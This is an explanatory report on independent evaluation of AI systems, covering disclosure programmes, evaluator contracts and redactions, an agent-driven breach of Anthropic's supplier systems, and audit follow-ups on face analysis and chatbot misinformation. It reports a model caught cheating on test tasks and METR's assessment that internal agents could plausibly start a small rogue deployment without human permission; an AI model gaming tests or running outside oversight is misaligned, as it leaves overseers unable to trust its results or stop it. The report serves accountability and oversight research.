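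Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. The US government had cut off access to Fable 5 within days of its launch, after an alleged cyber jailbreak, and Anthropic badly needed a credible process. The timing fits, but another explanation is also plausible. Cybersecurity has had disclosure customs for decades, and network defenders gain from learning how attacks work. Few people outside government can make similar use of the details of a weapons jailbreak. Either way, the cyber programme weakens any claim that every dangerous subject requires an NDA.

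### Who decides how serious a flaw is

A flaw's severity rating affects how quickly a company acts and, in a bounty programme, whether the finder gets paid. The company usually sets the rating alone, often using criteria it does not publish. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, a flaw that one developer puts in its top category might barely interest another. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. Even with those contacts, he finds that companies dispute severity, set their own timetable for fixes and do not guarantee they will act. He has a stake in how companies rate flaws, as does anyone whose findings a company has marked down, but few people have seen the process at so many companies.

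Private grading also affects what the public hears. Developers like to announce that outside red-teamers failed to break a model. If the company alone decides what counts as a universal jailbreak, that result depends on its grading as well as on the attacks. The company can reach a flattering total without hiding any reports if it classifies the awkward ones as "partial", and testers under an NDA cannot object in public.

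Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish grading criteria detailed enough for a biologist or security specialist to apply. Where the company grades the reports itself, an independent expert would ideally hear appeals. The company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to include each such case in published statistics. Very detailed criteria might help attackers identify the most valuable information, so some of the criteria for biological weapons may have to stay private. Appeals would then matter even more, because outsiders could not check the grading.

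Independent judging of flaw reports has a small precedent in a red-teaming event at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference. Participants received a document setting out what a model was for and which flaws counted. They submitted reports with statistical evidence, and an independent panel settled disputes. Longpre and colleagues cite the event as proof that structured outside testing is feasible at scale. However, a company that receives reports all year lacks the agreed scope and closing date of an organised event.

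Anthropic has also published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. If several developers use it, a finder will face the same standard at each of them. The scale will do less to reduce the conflict of interest if each developer still grades reports about its own models.

### Terms of service, bans and lawsuits

A company can stop an unaffiliated evaluator without going to court by banning their account. Most AI products show their answers only to account holders, so a banned evaluator can't continue testing or check later whether the company fixed the flaw. Stanford HAI reports that companies have suspended the accounts of researchers who reported flaws, and contrasts chatbots with social media, where much of the content is visible to everyone.

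Terms of service leave almost any systematic test open to challenge. Longpre and Appel point to bans on "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection". The second, read broadly, could cover a script that sends 200 harmless questions and saves the answers. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money". The clause doesn't mention research, but *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* treats it as a deterrent to people who study whether the product copies protected images. Testing for this may require generating such copies.

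In the best-known lawsuit of this kind, X Corp, which owns the social network X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 after the non-profit published research on hate speech on the platform. X Corp claimed that the group had broken its terms by scraping, or automatically collecting, posts, and sought damages for lost advertising. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X Corp wanted to punish the group for what it had said. X Corp appealed.

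By early October 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, had heard X's appeal to revive its claims against two non-profits. The judges seemed sceptical, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned the claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the groups could be liable for publishing true information. News coverage up to early December reports no ruling.

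A decision for the non-profits would help AI testers with the most frightening risk, having to pay for sales a company lost because a finding was true. It would not necessarily make scraping or jailbreaking acceptable under a contract, and it would not restore a banned account. The case has also lasted more than three years, and a small group can win such a case and still conclude that it cannot afford another such report.

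Testers who use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, face a newer legal uncertainty. In August 2026 Mike Masnick of Techdirt described another Ninth Circuit ruling, which held that under the federal hacking law a person, not the agent, does the "accessing", though it can be hard to tell which person. Someone who runs an agent on a permitted target may therefore be held responsible if it enters someone else's system. One company's safe harbour cannot waive another company's rights, so full protection would need a statute.

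### Anthropic and Cathedral

A company and outside testers can disagree even when the company has invited the testing, as a dispute in October 2026 showed. Cathedral, a security start-up founded months earlier by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to get into some of Anthropic's internal business systems. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that Cathedral was working under Anthropic's disclosure programme. The agents got in through other companies' business software, which Anthropic used for tasks such as sales and administration, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages. They did not break into the Claude model.

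Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said it had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, Anthropic's source code or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The two companies mostly agree on what happened, but agree much less on whether Cathedral behaved properly.

The fullest account of that disagreement is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Washington Post*'s reporting. Anthropic accused Cathedral of failing to follow all the programme's rules, of not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems and of exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral answered that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice.

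Both companies could be sincere. A tester has to view some data to prove that it was exposed, and "minimum" could mean one file name or a dozen salary records. Good rules of engagement would state in advance how much data a tester may view, whether suppliers' software is within bounds, when to stop, and what records of the test to hand over. Press accounts do not identify the rule that Anthropic believes Cathedral broke. A complete log of the agents' actions would probably settle whether Cathedral left anything out of its report, and the companies could give one to a neutral reviewer without publishing it.

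The headline figure of under 12 hours may also leave out part of the attempt. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the *Washington Post* that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the suppliers' tools. Both statements can be true if the 12 hours cover only the route that worked. The days of failed attempts are part of the evidence about how well Anthropic protects its systems.

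Each company had a commercial reason to describe the incident in its own favor. Cathedral sells AI security tools to government agencies and businesses, and a break-in at a famous AI company is good advertising for them. Anthropic had a reputation for security to protect. It said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. That statement does not show how much of the activity the monitoring missed.

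The *Washington Post* asked Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the coding company Cognition, to review Cathedral's draft report. According to 凤凰网, Stamos thought that the researchers had found a significant problem that many companies share, and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better. His assessment supports the finding but does not clear Cathedral of breaking the rules. A company may have a fair complaint about a tester's conduct and still need to fix the flaw. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed that they had repaired it.

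## What contracted evaluators may publish

Evaluators who work under an agreement with a developer have little reason to fear a ban or a lawsuit for testing its models. In exchange, they usually accept limits on what they can publish. Readers have seldom known those limits because the contract itself may be confidential. Since late 2025, however, OpenAI and the non-profit evaluator METR have published some of the terms they work under.

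### OpenAI's contract terms

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces three excerpts from its agreements with organisations that test its models before release. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual contracts may differ. Two excerpts use the term "Supplier" for the evaluator. The third, whose terms are looser, uses "Researcher", so the excerpts probably come from two kinds of contract.

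A supplier to OpenAI must keep confidential the terms of its contract, its own work product, and whatever it learns about OpenAI's business, technology or research while doing the work. An evaluator's findings are therefore OpenAI's confidential information by default. The duty does not cover information that is already public, that the supplier already had, or that it properly received from someone else.

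A separate clause lets the supplier use its work non-commercially in research and education. The supplier needs OpenAI's written consent before revealing confidential information or publishing anything, even a paper that contains no confidential information. The published wording sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer and does not limit its grounds for refusing.

The same clause treats the outputs of a non-public model, and anything the supplier discovers by using one, as confidential. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the date the supplier wants to publish. Launching a model lifts this restriction only for the version launched, because the definition covers "versions and snapshots". Suppose an evaluator finds in July that a snapshot gives dangerous medical advice in 20 of 200 conversations, and OpenAI fixes the problem before launching the model in August. The July result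 stays confidential unless OpenAI agrees to release it, although it may be the best evidence of what the outside test achieved.

Under the looser terms, a researcher can publish non-commercial work on the generally available version of a product without asking permission. Results from any other version need written approval. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. Two years is a long wait for an AI product, since OpenAI launched GPT-5 only 15 months after GPT-4o.

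Under the exception for released versions, evaluators can repeat a test on the public product after launch and publish the new result. But the product's filters may hide the behaviour they saw earlier, so the new result can't always replace the original.

OpenAI describes its review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but its contract with METR gave it more power, as METR acknowledged when it evaluated the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). METR worked under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Both sides understood informally that the staff would look only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

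OpenAI did approve the publication of some unwelcome findings. METR reported that it caught the model cheating on test tasks more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same basic software. One of METR's main measurements is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. The cheating made this measurement almost useless, because the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. Outsiders can't tell how often developers have refused approval, because the refused reports are never published.

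### Publication rights at other companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared eight developers' arrangements for outside testing in the Winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. It found no mention of outside testing for the models it examined from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The other five developers differed in how much they let evaluators publish and how much they disclosed about those evaluators.

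| Developer and model | When evaluators may publish | Who wrote the company's account | Evaluators named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | After company review and possible redaction | Anthropic | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Without approval for independent tests of the released model; otherwise after review | OpenAI, which let evaluators check its summary and had the final say over the system card | Yes |
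| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not stated | Google DeepMind | No |
| xAI, Grok 4 | After company review and possible redaction | Not stated | No |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Without approval once the model is released | Not stated | Yes |

Much of this comes from the companies' answers to a survey, so it describes what they say they allow. xAI reported the longest period in the comparison, giving evaluators more than five weeks with a version of the model that had no safety training or filters. Its answer is especially hard to check because it did not name the evaluators, so readers cannot ask them what they found.

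Google DeepMind let its outside testers choose their own methods and paid them for their time. Its own staff then rated how harmful the model's answers were and wrote the reports. The company could rate a failure as minor even if a tester considered it serious, and readers would not know whom to ask for a second opinion.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, has the most permissive written rule, but the evaluator it named belongs to China's industry ministry. A state body may have its own reasons to publish or withhold a result, whatever the developer allows.

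OpenAI named nine outside testers of GPT-5 and showed them its summaries of their work so they could correct mistakes. This protects the testers from being misquoted, but an accurate summary can still leave out the most worrying result. METR also published its own full report on GPT-5, which readers can compare with the system card. When an evaluator has no separate report, readers see only the results the developer chose to include.

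### METR's pilot with four companies

In early 2026 METR persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to accept different terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, examined whether AI agents that the four companies were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but not one highly robust against efforts to stop it.

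Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. Finally, METR wrote the public report, which is more than 300 pages long according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

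The companies had no right to approve METR's public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, as notice, and made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. A company could remove a confidential fact about itself but could not veto the conclusion METR drew from it. OpenAI's supplier contract lets OpenAI block both the fact and the conclusion.

METR acknowledged the pilot's weaknesses. Until a company had approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without anyone announcing that it had taken part. Readers therefore can't tell whether a developer missing from the report was never invited, declined, or withdrew after reading an unfavourable private draft. As in Dye's model, they can't hold its silence against it. The right to leave also gives a company bargaining power even if it stays, because METR would lose part of its report if the company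 left.

METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It contested redactions only when it had a relatively strong reason to, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, though it stands by what it published.

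Leaving out a weak claim is ordinary editing, but the pilot's readers would need to know whether METR also left out equally weak claims that were favourable to the companies. METR does not say. If it required stronger evidence for criticism than for praise, the report would favour the companies even if every sentence in it were true. The missing comparisons are a more definite loss, because a government or business would want them when deciding which developer to trust.

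### What a redaction statement can tell a reader

The pilot report opens with a redaction statement, in which the evaluator says whether the company removed anything important to the conclusions. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important beyond what the report explicitly noted. Such a statement lets an evaluator warn readers that an important fact is missing, even if the evaluator can't reveal it.

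Whether readers learn of a redaction depends on what the evaluator considers important. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called this judgement subjective. The companies had several interesting supporting details removed, and METR did not mention those removals. A reader might have found some of the details important or noticed a pattern that METR did not.

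Listing what was removed makes a redacted report more informative. Lucas Sato of METR gave such a list in an online discussion of an OpenAI evaluation. The redactions included details of a checklist of assurances from the company, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato said none of them had affected the conclusions. Readers have to take his word for that, but they can see that the redactions included raw evidence as well as company secrets.

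A redaction statement also reveals little about evidence that was never in the document. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had no specific redactions to comment on, although the Anthropic report under review relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that the public could not see. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to exclude them. If a company also withholds a record from the evaluator, the evaluator has no redaction to assess.

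In October 2026, Anthropic went further than the pilot when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its own risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company could not veto the six evaluators' conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic could still require certain sensitive findings to be redacted. Both descriptions are fair, and a report the following month showed how much redaction could remove.

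METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details might help rival developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some items were hard to describe without revealing them.

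METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers most need to see evidence when experts could interpret it differently, and here they have to rely on METR's interpretation. METR at least warns them of this. Under OpenAI's supplier terms, an evaluator would have needed the company's approval to publish even that warning.

### Access and time

The depth of an evaluator's access affects how much of its evidence it can publish. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to both the model and information about it. At the lowest, an evaluator can question the model and gets only basic facts, such as the system prompt and brief assurances about the company's own tests. They think this might be enough for a minor update. At the middle level, the evaluator can also see some of the model's internal workings and learn how the company ran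 its tests, including sample sizes and error ranges. This would suit a model much more capable than the last. The highest level adds full access to the model's internals, complete internal reports and red-teaming transcripts, and might suit cases where a release depends on the result.

Deeper access should make an evaluator's conclusions more accurate, but it also lets the developer keep a larger share of the evidence secret. Someone who tests a public chatbot can publish every conversation. METR's staff at Anthropic could learn far more, but they could not publish most of what they found most informative. The public benefits from having both kinds of test, because readers can check the chatbot conversations without trusting anyone's summary.

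Extra access is of little use without time to exploit it. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing periods that companies and evaluators had made public. An AI model did much of the compiling, with human spot checks, and many companies publish no figures, so the list is a rough guide. These examples come from it:

| Model | Evaluator | Reported testing period |
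|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

These periods are short by evaluators' own standards. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, says that assessing a substantially new system often takes at least 20 business days. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) notes that its staff contributed to the standard, and evaluators naturally want more time. Even so, three business days is less than a sixth of that.

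A lack of time can leave an evaluator with nothing to publish. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the model's launch. It decided not to provide a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card. If Anthropic had said only that Apollo received access, readers could easily have assumed that Apollo found nothing wrong.

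Developers have some good reasons for short tests. Supporting an evaluator takes staff time, and a long test can delay a launch. Charnock and colleagues add that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the evaluator describes a version nobody will use. These are reasons to limit testing before launch, but they are much weaker reasons to end it at launch. An evaluator could publish a preliminary finding on launch day and a fuller one a month later if it kept access to the same version.

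### Payment and dependence on access

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, in money or free use of its models, and says that some decline. Its post promises that no payment depends on the results, but the contract excerpts do not include that promise. The promise rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract still has a reason to avoid offending OpenAI.

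One practical reason to pay evaluators is that the field needs people who understand both AI and a subject such as biosecurity, and they could earn a living elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, points out that few organisations can test rigorously and securely. It wants sustainable ways of funding assessments, but does not say who should pay.

METR avoids the problem by relying on donations. It says it does not accept payment for evaluations, funding from AI companies, or donations from employees of the leading developers. It raises enough money to sustain this policy. According to its *Updates* page, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A small specialist firm could hardly count on raising that much, so donations are unlikely to support the whole field.

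An evaluator that refuses a company's money still needs its cooperation. METR uses large amounts of free model access from developers in its research. Of the 15 model evaluation reports that METR lists, 12 were partnerships with a developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. METR can examine an unreleased or internal model only if the developer invites it, and a company that disliked the last report could decline to invite it again. A reader commented under METR's summary of the pilot that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does.

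Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An auditor with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

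The social ties are a fair reason for caution, though METR has since published some unwelcome conclusions. Seven weeks after Gyges's article, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from certain models was low, but said the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it, but it can still decide which evaluators to let in.

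### Arguments about confidentiality

Both sides accept that developers need to protect some information. METR considers it very reasonable for a company to check a report for trade secrets, and thinks evaluators would learn less if companies could not share technical details in confidence. The Frontier Model Forum would give assessors only "the minimum information necessary" and expects them to show that they can protect it. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

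An evaluator's own precautions can restrict its staff more than the contract does. METR gives each non-public model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and allows only the researchers who work on it to see its answers. Under its policy, METR tells staff not to use non-public information when they comment on developers. It also warns them against confirming that they lack access to a model, since a listener could work out by elimination which models they can access. These rules help METR keep the companies' trust, but they leave the outsiders who know most about a company less free to discuss it than most others are.

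The forum sees outside assessment as a complement to internal testing, useful for checking a company's work, trying different methods or adding expertise. When outsiders add expertise, they mainly design tests for the company's internal use, so there may never be a separate report. The forum's list of what makes an assessment effective covers rigour, expertise, access and security, but not a right to publish, so a company could follow all of this advice and learn a great deal from its evaluators without sharing any of it with the public.

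Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, makes a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which would apply even to a perfectly independent evaluator. She argues that the study of how people might lose control of AI has no settled methods, and that companies don't make standard claims an auditor could mark true or false. An expert's verdict is therefore largely opaque judgement, and other researchers can't improve on it without seeing the evidence. Her argument is strongest for that kind of risk. A private test of whether a parental alert arrives needs much less interpretation, and a short account of the method and the number of attempts would tell readers most of what they need.

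Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the material to evaluators, who then share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". This is a reasonable compromise when the evaluator can share a good part of the evidence. The November report falls well short of that because it gave readers the conclusions but little of the best evidence.

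### Assessing companies on a schedule

METR wants evaluators to assess companies regularly instead of focusing on one model at its launch. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR calls this approach much more promising for risks from AI systems that pursue unintended goals. One reason is that developers use models internally before releasing them, and sometimes without ever releasing them. METR followed the pilot with a second exercise between August and October 2026.

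METR has also published a proposal for what future assessments should cover. Evaluators would examine a developer's internal incidents and consider whether training might be hiding evidence of worse behaviour. They would also assess whether the company's AI agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the development of more capable models. The proposal describes how developers could work with METR to produce this evidence and publish it.

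Reporting on a regular schedule would ease the conflict between thorough testing and launch dates. If METR reported on the same companies every six months, readers would also notice when one was missing, whereas today they may not know an evaluation was ever planned. That would work only if METR announced the participants at the start and stopped letting them leave silently. Some companies might then refuse to join, but readers would at least know which ones had agreed.

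## What companies changed after public audits

Outside evaluators rarely see a company's internal records, but they can check whether a product changed by running the same test before and after they publish, though few have. The best-documented case, from 2018, involves face-analysis software. The longest series of repeated chatbot tests covers false claims in the news.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

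*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii sold the programs to software developers; Megvii's was called Face++. Existing test collections consisted mostly of light-skinned faces, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The new set was 44.6% women and 46.4% people with darker skin. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

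The researchers followed a procedure close to coordinated disclosure. On 19 December 2017 they sent the paper to all three companies with the company names removed. The companies had 52 days to respond before the *New York Times* reported the findings on 9 February 2018 and linked to the full version, which named them. IBM replied with results from an updated program, and Buolamwini presented these alongside the audit. IBM released its new version 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

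*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on 21 August 2018 with the same portraits and added Amazon and Kairos, a small face-recognition company. The table shows the percentage of faces that each program got wrong.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Darker-skinned men, August 2018 | Lighter-skinned women, August 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, August 2018 | All faces, August 2018 |
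|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Megvii | 34.5 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 4.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 | 1.3 | 6.4 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 | 1.3 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 8.7 |

All three companies in the first audit improved most on darker-skinned women, the group their programs had misclassified most often. Even IBM, which improved least, went from about 94 mistakes to 46 on the roughly 270 women in that group, a change too large to be chance. Buolamwini co-wrote both papers, so she was measuring the success of her own audit, and Gebru worked at Microsoft Research. But the scoring left little room for favouritism, because each guess either matched the recorded gender or did not.

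The companies' public statements were a poor guide to how much they improved. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions and stressed the importance of more diverse training data. Microsoft also set up an internal ethics committee, and IBM published a set of principles. Megvii said the least in English but reduced errors for darker-skinned women the most.

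IBM measured its new error rate for darker-skinned women at 3.5%, while the follow-up audit found 17%. IBM counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%, whereas the auditors counted every answer. Both figures may be accurate. A developer who discarded answers below that threshold would see few mistakes but would get no usable answer for some faces.

To help fix the problem, IBM built a large collection of more varied faces from photographs on Flickr, but the people in the photographs had not agreed to appear in a face-recognition dataset.

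### Why Amazon and Kairos are a weak comparison

In August 2018, Amazon's and Kairos's programs did far worse on darker-skinned women than those of the three companies named in the first audit. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that Amazon's and Kairos's rates of improvement are unknown, because nobody had run the test on their programs in 2017. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that being named made the difference.

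The missing measurement could change the conclusion a great deal. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 45% in May 2017, it would have fallen by almost 14 points without the audit naming Amazon, leaving only about four of IBM's 18 points of improvement for the audit to explain. If Amazon's rate had been 31% all along, the audit could plausibly account for nearly all of IBM's improvement. Across all faces, Amazon and Kairos already had lower error rates in 2018 than IBM (12.1%) and Megvii (9.9%) had in 2017.

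The researchers chose Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades, and Amazon because of news that it was promoting its software to the police. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had run its own test of Amazon's product. Both companies were therefore already under some pressure to improve, which would make the effect of naming look smaller than it was.

### Amazon's rebuttal

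Amazon disputed the follow-up in January 2019. Matt Wood, who ran AI at its cloud division, objected that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, rather than facial recognition, which matches a face to a known person. He added that they had used an outdated version, and that Amazon's own matching tests with the current one had produced no false matches at a 99% confidence threshold. Buolamwini answered that some customers might still be using the older version. She also doubted that a company with one biased face product could assume its others were unbiased.

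Amazon was right that guessing gender and matching faces are different tasks. A program could do the first badly and the second well, so the 31% error rate did not show how often police would get a false match. But later evidence supported Buolamwini's suspicion about the industry as a whole. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones. Amazon had not submitted its software, so the study did not show whether Amazon's face matching had the same problem.

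In June 2020 Amazon stopped police use of its facial recognition for a year, and in 2021 it extended the ban indefinitely. IBM left the facial recognition market, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until Congress regulated it. These decisions came during and after the nationwide protests over racial equality. Several cities had already restricted the technology, and Amazon shareholders had cited Gender Shades in a letter asking the company to stop selling it to police. The audit gave critics evidence, but the timing suggests that the protests influenced the companies more than the error rates did.

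### NewsGuard begins to name chatbots

NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, has tested chatbots since July 2024. In a typical audit, it takes 10 false claims circulating online and asks each chatbot about each claim in three ways: a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a request for help spreading it. Its analysts record whether each of the chatbot's 30 answers refutes the claim, repeats it or avoids the subject.

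For a year, NewsGuard published only combined results for all the chatbots. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defended this by saying that the whole industry had the problem and that naming the chatbots would draw undue attention to the worst performer. NewsGuard sent the named results of its May 2025 audit only to employees of AI companies. The developers still said little about the audits in public. In *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*, the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre invited ten companies to respond to an earlier audit, and none did.

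NewsGuard (2025) began naming the chatbots in its results that September. It said it had kept the results anonymous to encourage companies to cooperate, but that the stakes were now too high and it had enough data on each company. Anthropic's Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers, Google's Gemini in 17%, Microsoft's Copilot and Mistral's Le Chat in 37% each, ChatGPT and Meta AI in 40% each, Perplexity in 47%, and Inflection's Pi in 57%. Each chatbot gave only 30 answers, so the gap between Copilot and ChatGPT is a single answer.

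The combined results before and after the change look like this:

| Audit | Repeated a false claim | Gave no real answer | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 49% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 40% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| August 2025, the first with names | 35% | 0% | 35% |
| January 2026 | More than 28% | Not stated | Not stated |

The chatbots' rate of false claims nearly doubled in a year, as NewsGuard's September 2025 headline said, but their total failures fell from 49% to 35%. The chatbots had gained web search and stopped declining questions about the news, so they gave more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Whether this is progress depends on whether a refusal is better than a false answer.

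These figures show no sign that naming the companies helped. The rate in January 2026 was lower than in August 2025, but about the same as in June 2025, before the change of policy. The rate also rose or fell by several points from month to month, partly because NewsGuard tests new claims each time and some are harder than others. Its latest regular audit, from May 2026, can't yet help most readers, because NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) gives no overall rate and the full report requires registration.

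NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells data that AI companies can use to train models and build safeguards, so an alarming result helps advertise its product. Because these companies are potential customers, NewsGuard also has a reason not to offend them, which may have made anonymity attractive.

### Two named companies a few months later

In April 2026 NewsGuard tested Le Chat on false claims about the war in Iran. *Mistral’s Le Chat, Europe’s Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026) reported that the chatbot repeated them in 15 of 30 answers in English and 17 of 30 in French. In the audits of August 2024 and August 2025 it had repeated false claims in 11 of 30. The audits used different claims, so the comparison can't show that Le Chat had become worse, but it doesn't suggest improvement either. Most of the failures came from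 leading questions and requests to help spread a claim. Neutral questions produced one false answer in ten in each language.

Mistral did not reply to NewsGuard's emails. The French armed forces ministry, one of its important customers, may have had little reason to press for a change. The ministry signed an agreement with Mistral in January 2026 and said its staff would use a customised version without internet access, so falsehoods that the public version picks up from the web would not reach them by the same route.

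Claude, which performed best when NewsGuard first named the chatbots in its results, did worse in a separate test that month. In *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) asked it 20 ordinary questions (neutral or leading) about pro-Kremlin falsehoods. In three answers, it repeated the claim and cited Russian state-affiliated media. In seven earlier audits, it had cited such media in 4% of its answers to similar questions. If the true rate were still 4%, three or more such answers out of 20 would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The real odds are probably higher, because NewsGuard asked about each claim twice and one bad source could affect both answers. The result justifies a larger test but is weak evidence of a lasting decline.

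NewsGuard emailed Anthropic on a Thursday and published the following Monday. Anthropic asked about the method on Friday and received an explanation, but had not commented on the findings by publication. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii had seven weeks to answer Gender Shades. Four days, including a weekend, may be enough time to write a press statement, but it is hardly enough to reproduce 20 answers and find out why some were wrong.

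### Fixing only the test

A company can improve its score by correcting only the answers that an auditor complains about. Suppose a chatbot fails on 30 of 100 questions and the company blocks those 30. The chatbot will then pass the same test perfectly, but could still fail on 30 of 100 new questions.

Microsoft may have changed Bing in 2026 in response to a public test. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard that used 30 questions about false claims from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots refuted the claims about three-quarters of the time, but the AI summaries in Microsoft's Bing search engine failed to refute most of them. After NPR shared the failed questions with Microsoft, Bing no longer showed AI summaries for those questions. Nobody has published a test of whether Bing does better on similar questions that Microsoft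 never saw.

Google said it had already updated some of its responses, but it disputed the method, arguing that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and that questions like NPR's are rare. The objection about rarity is reasonable if the test is meant to measure how often ordinary users see falsehoods. It is a much weaker defence of the answers, because NPR was testing what happens when somebody asks such a question.

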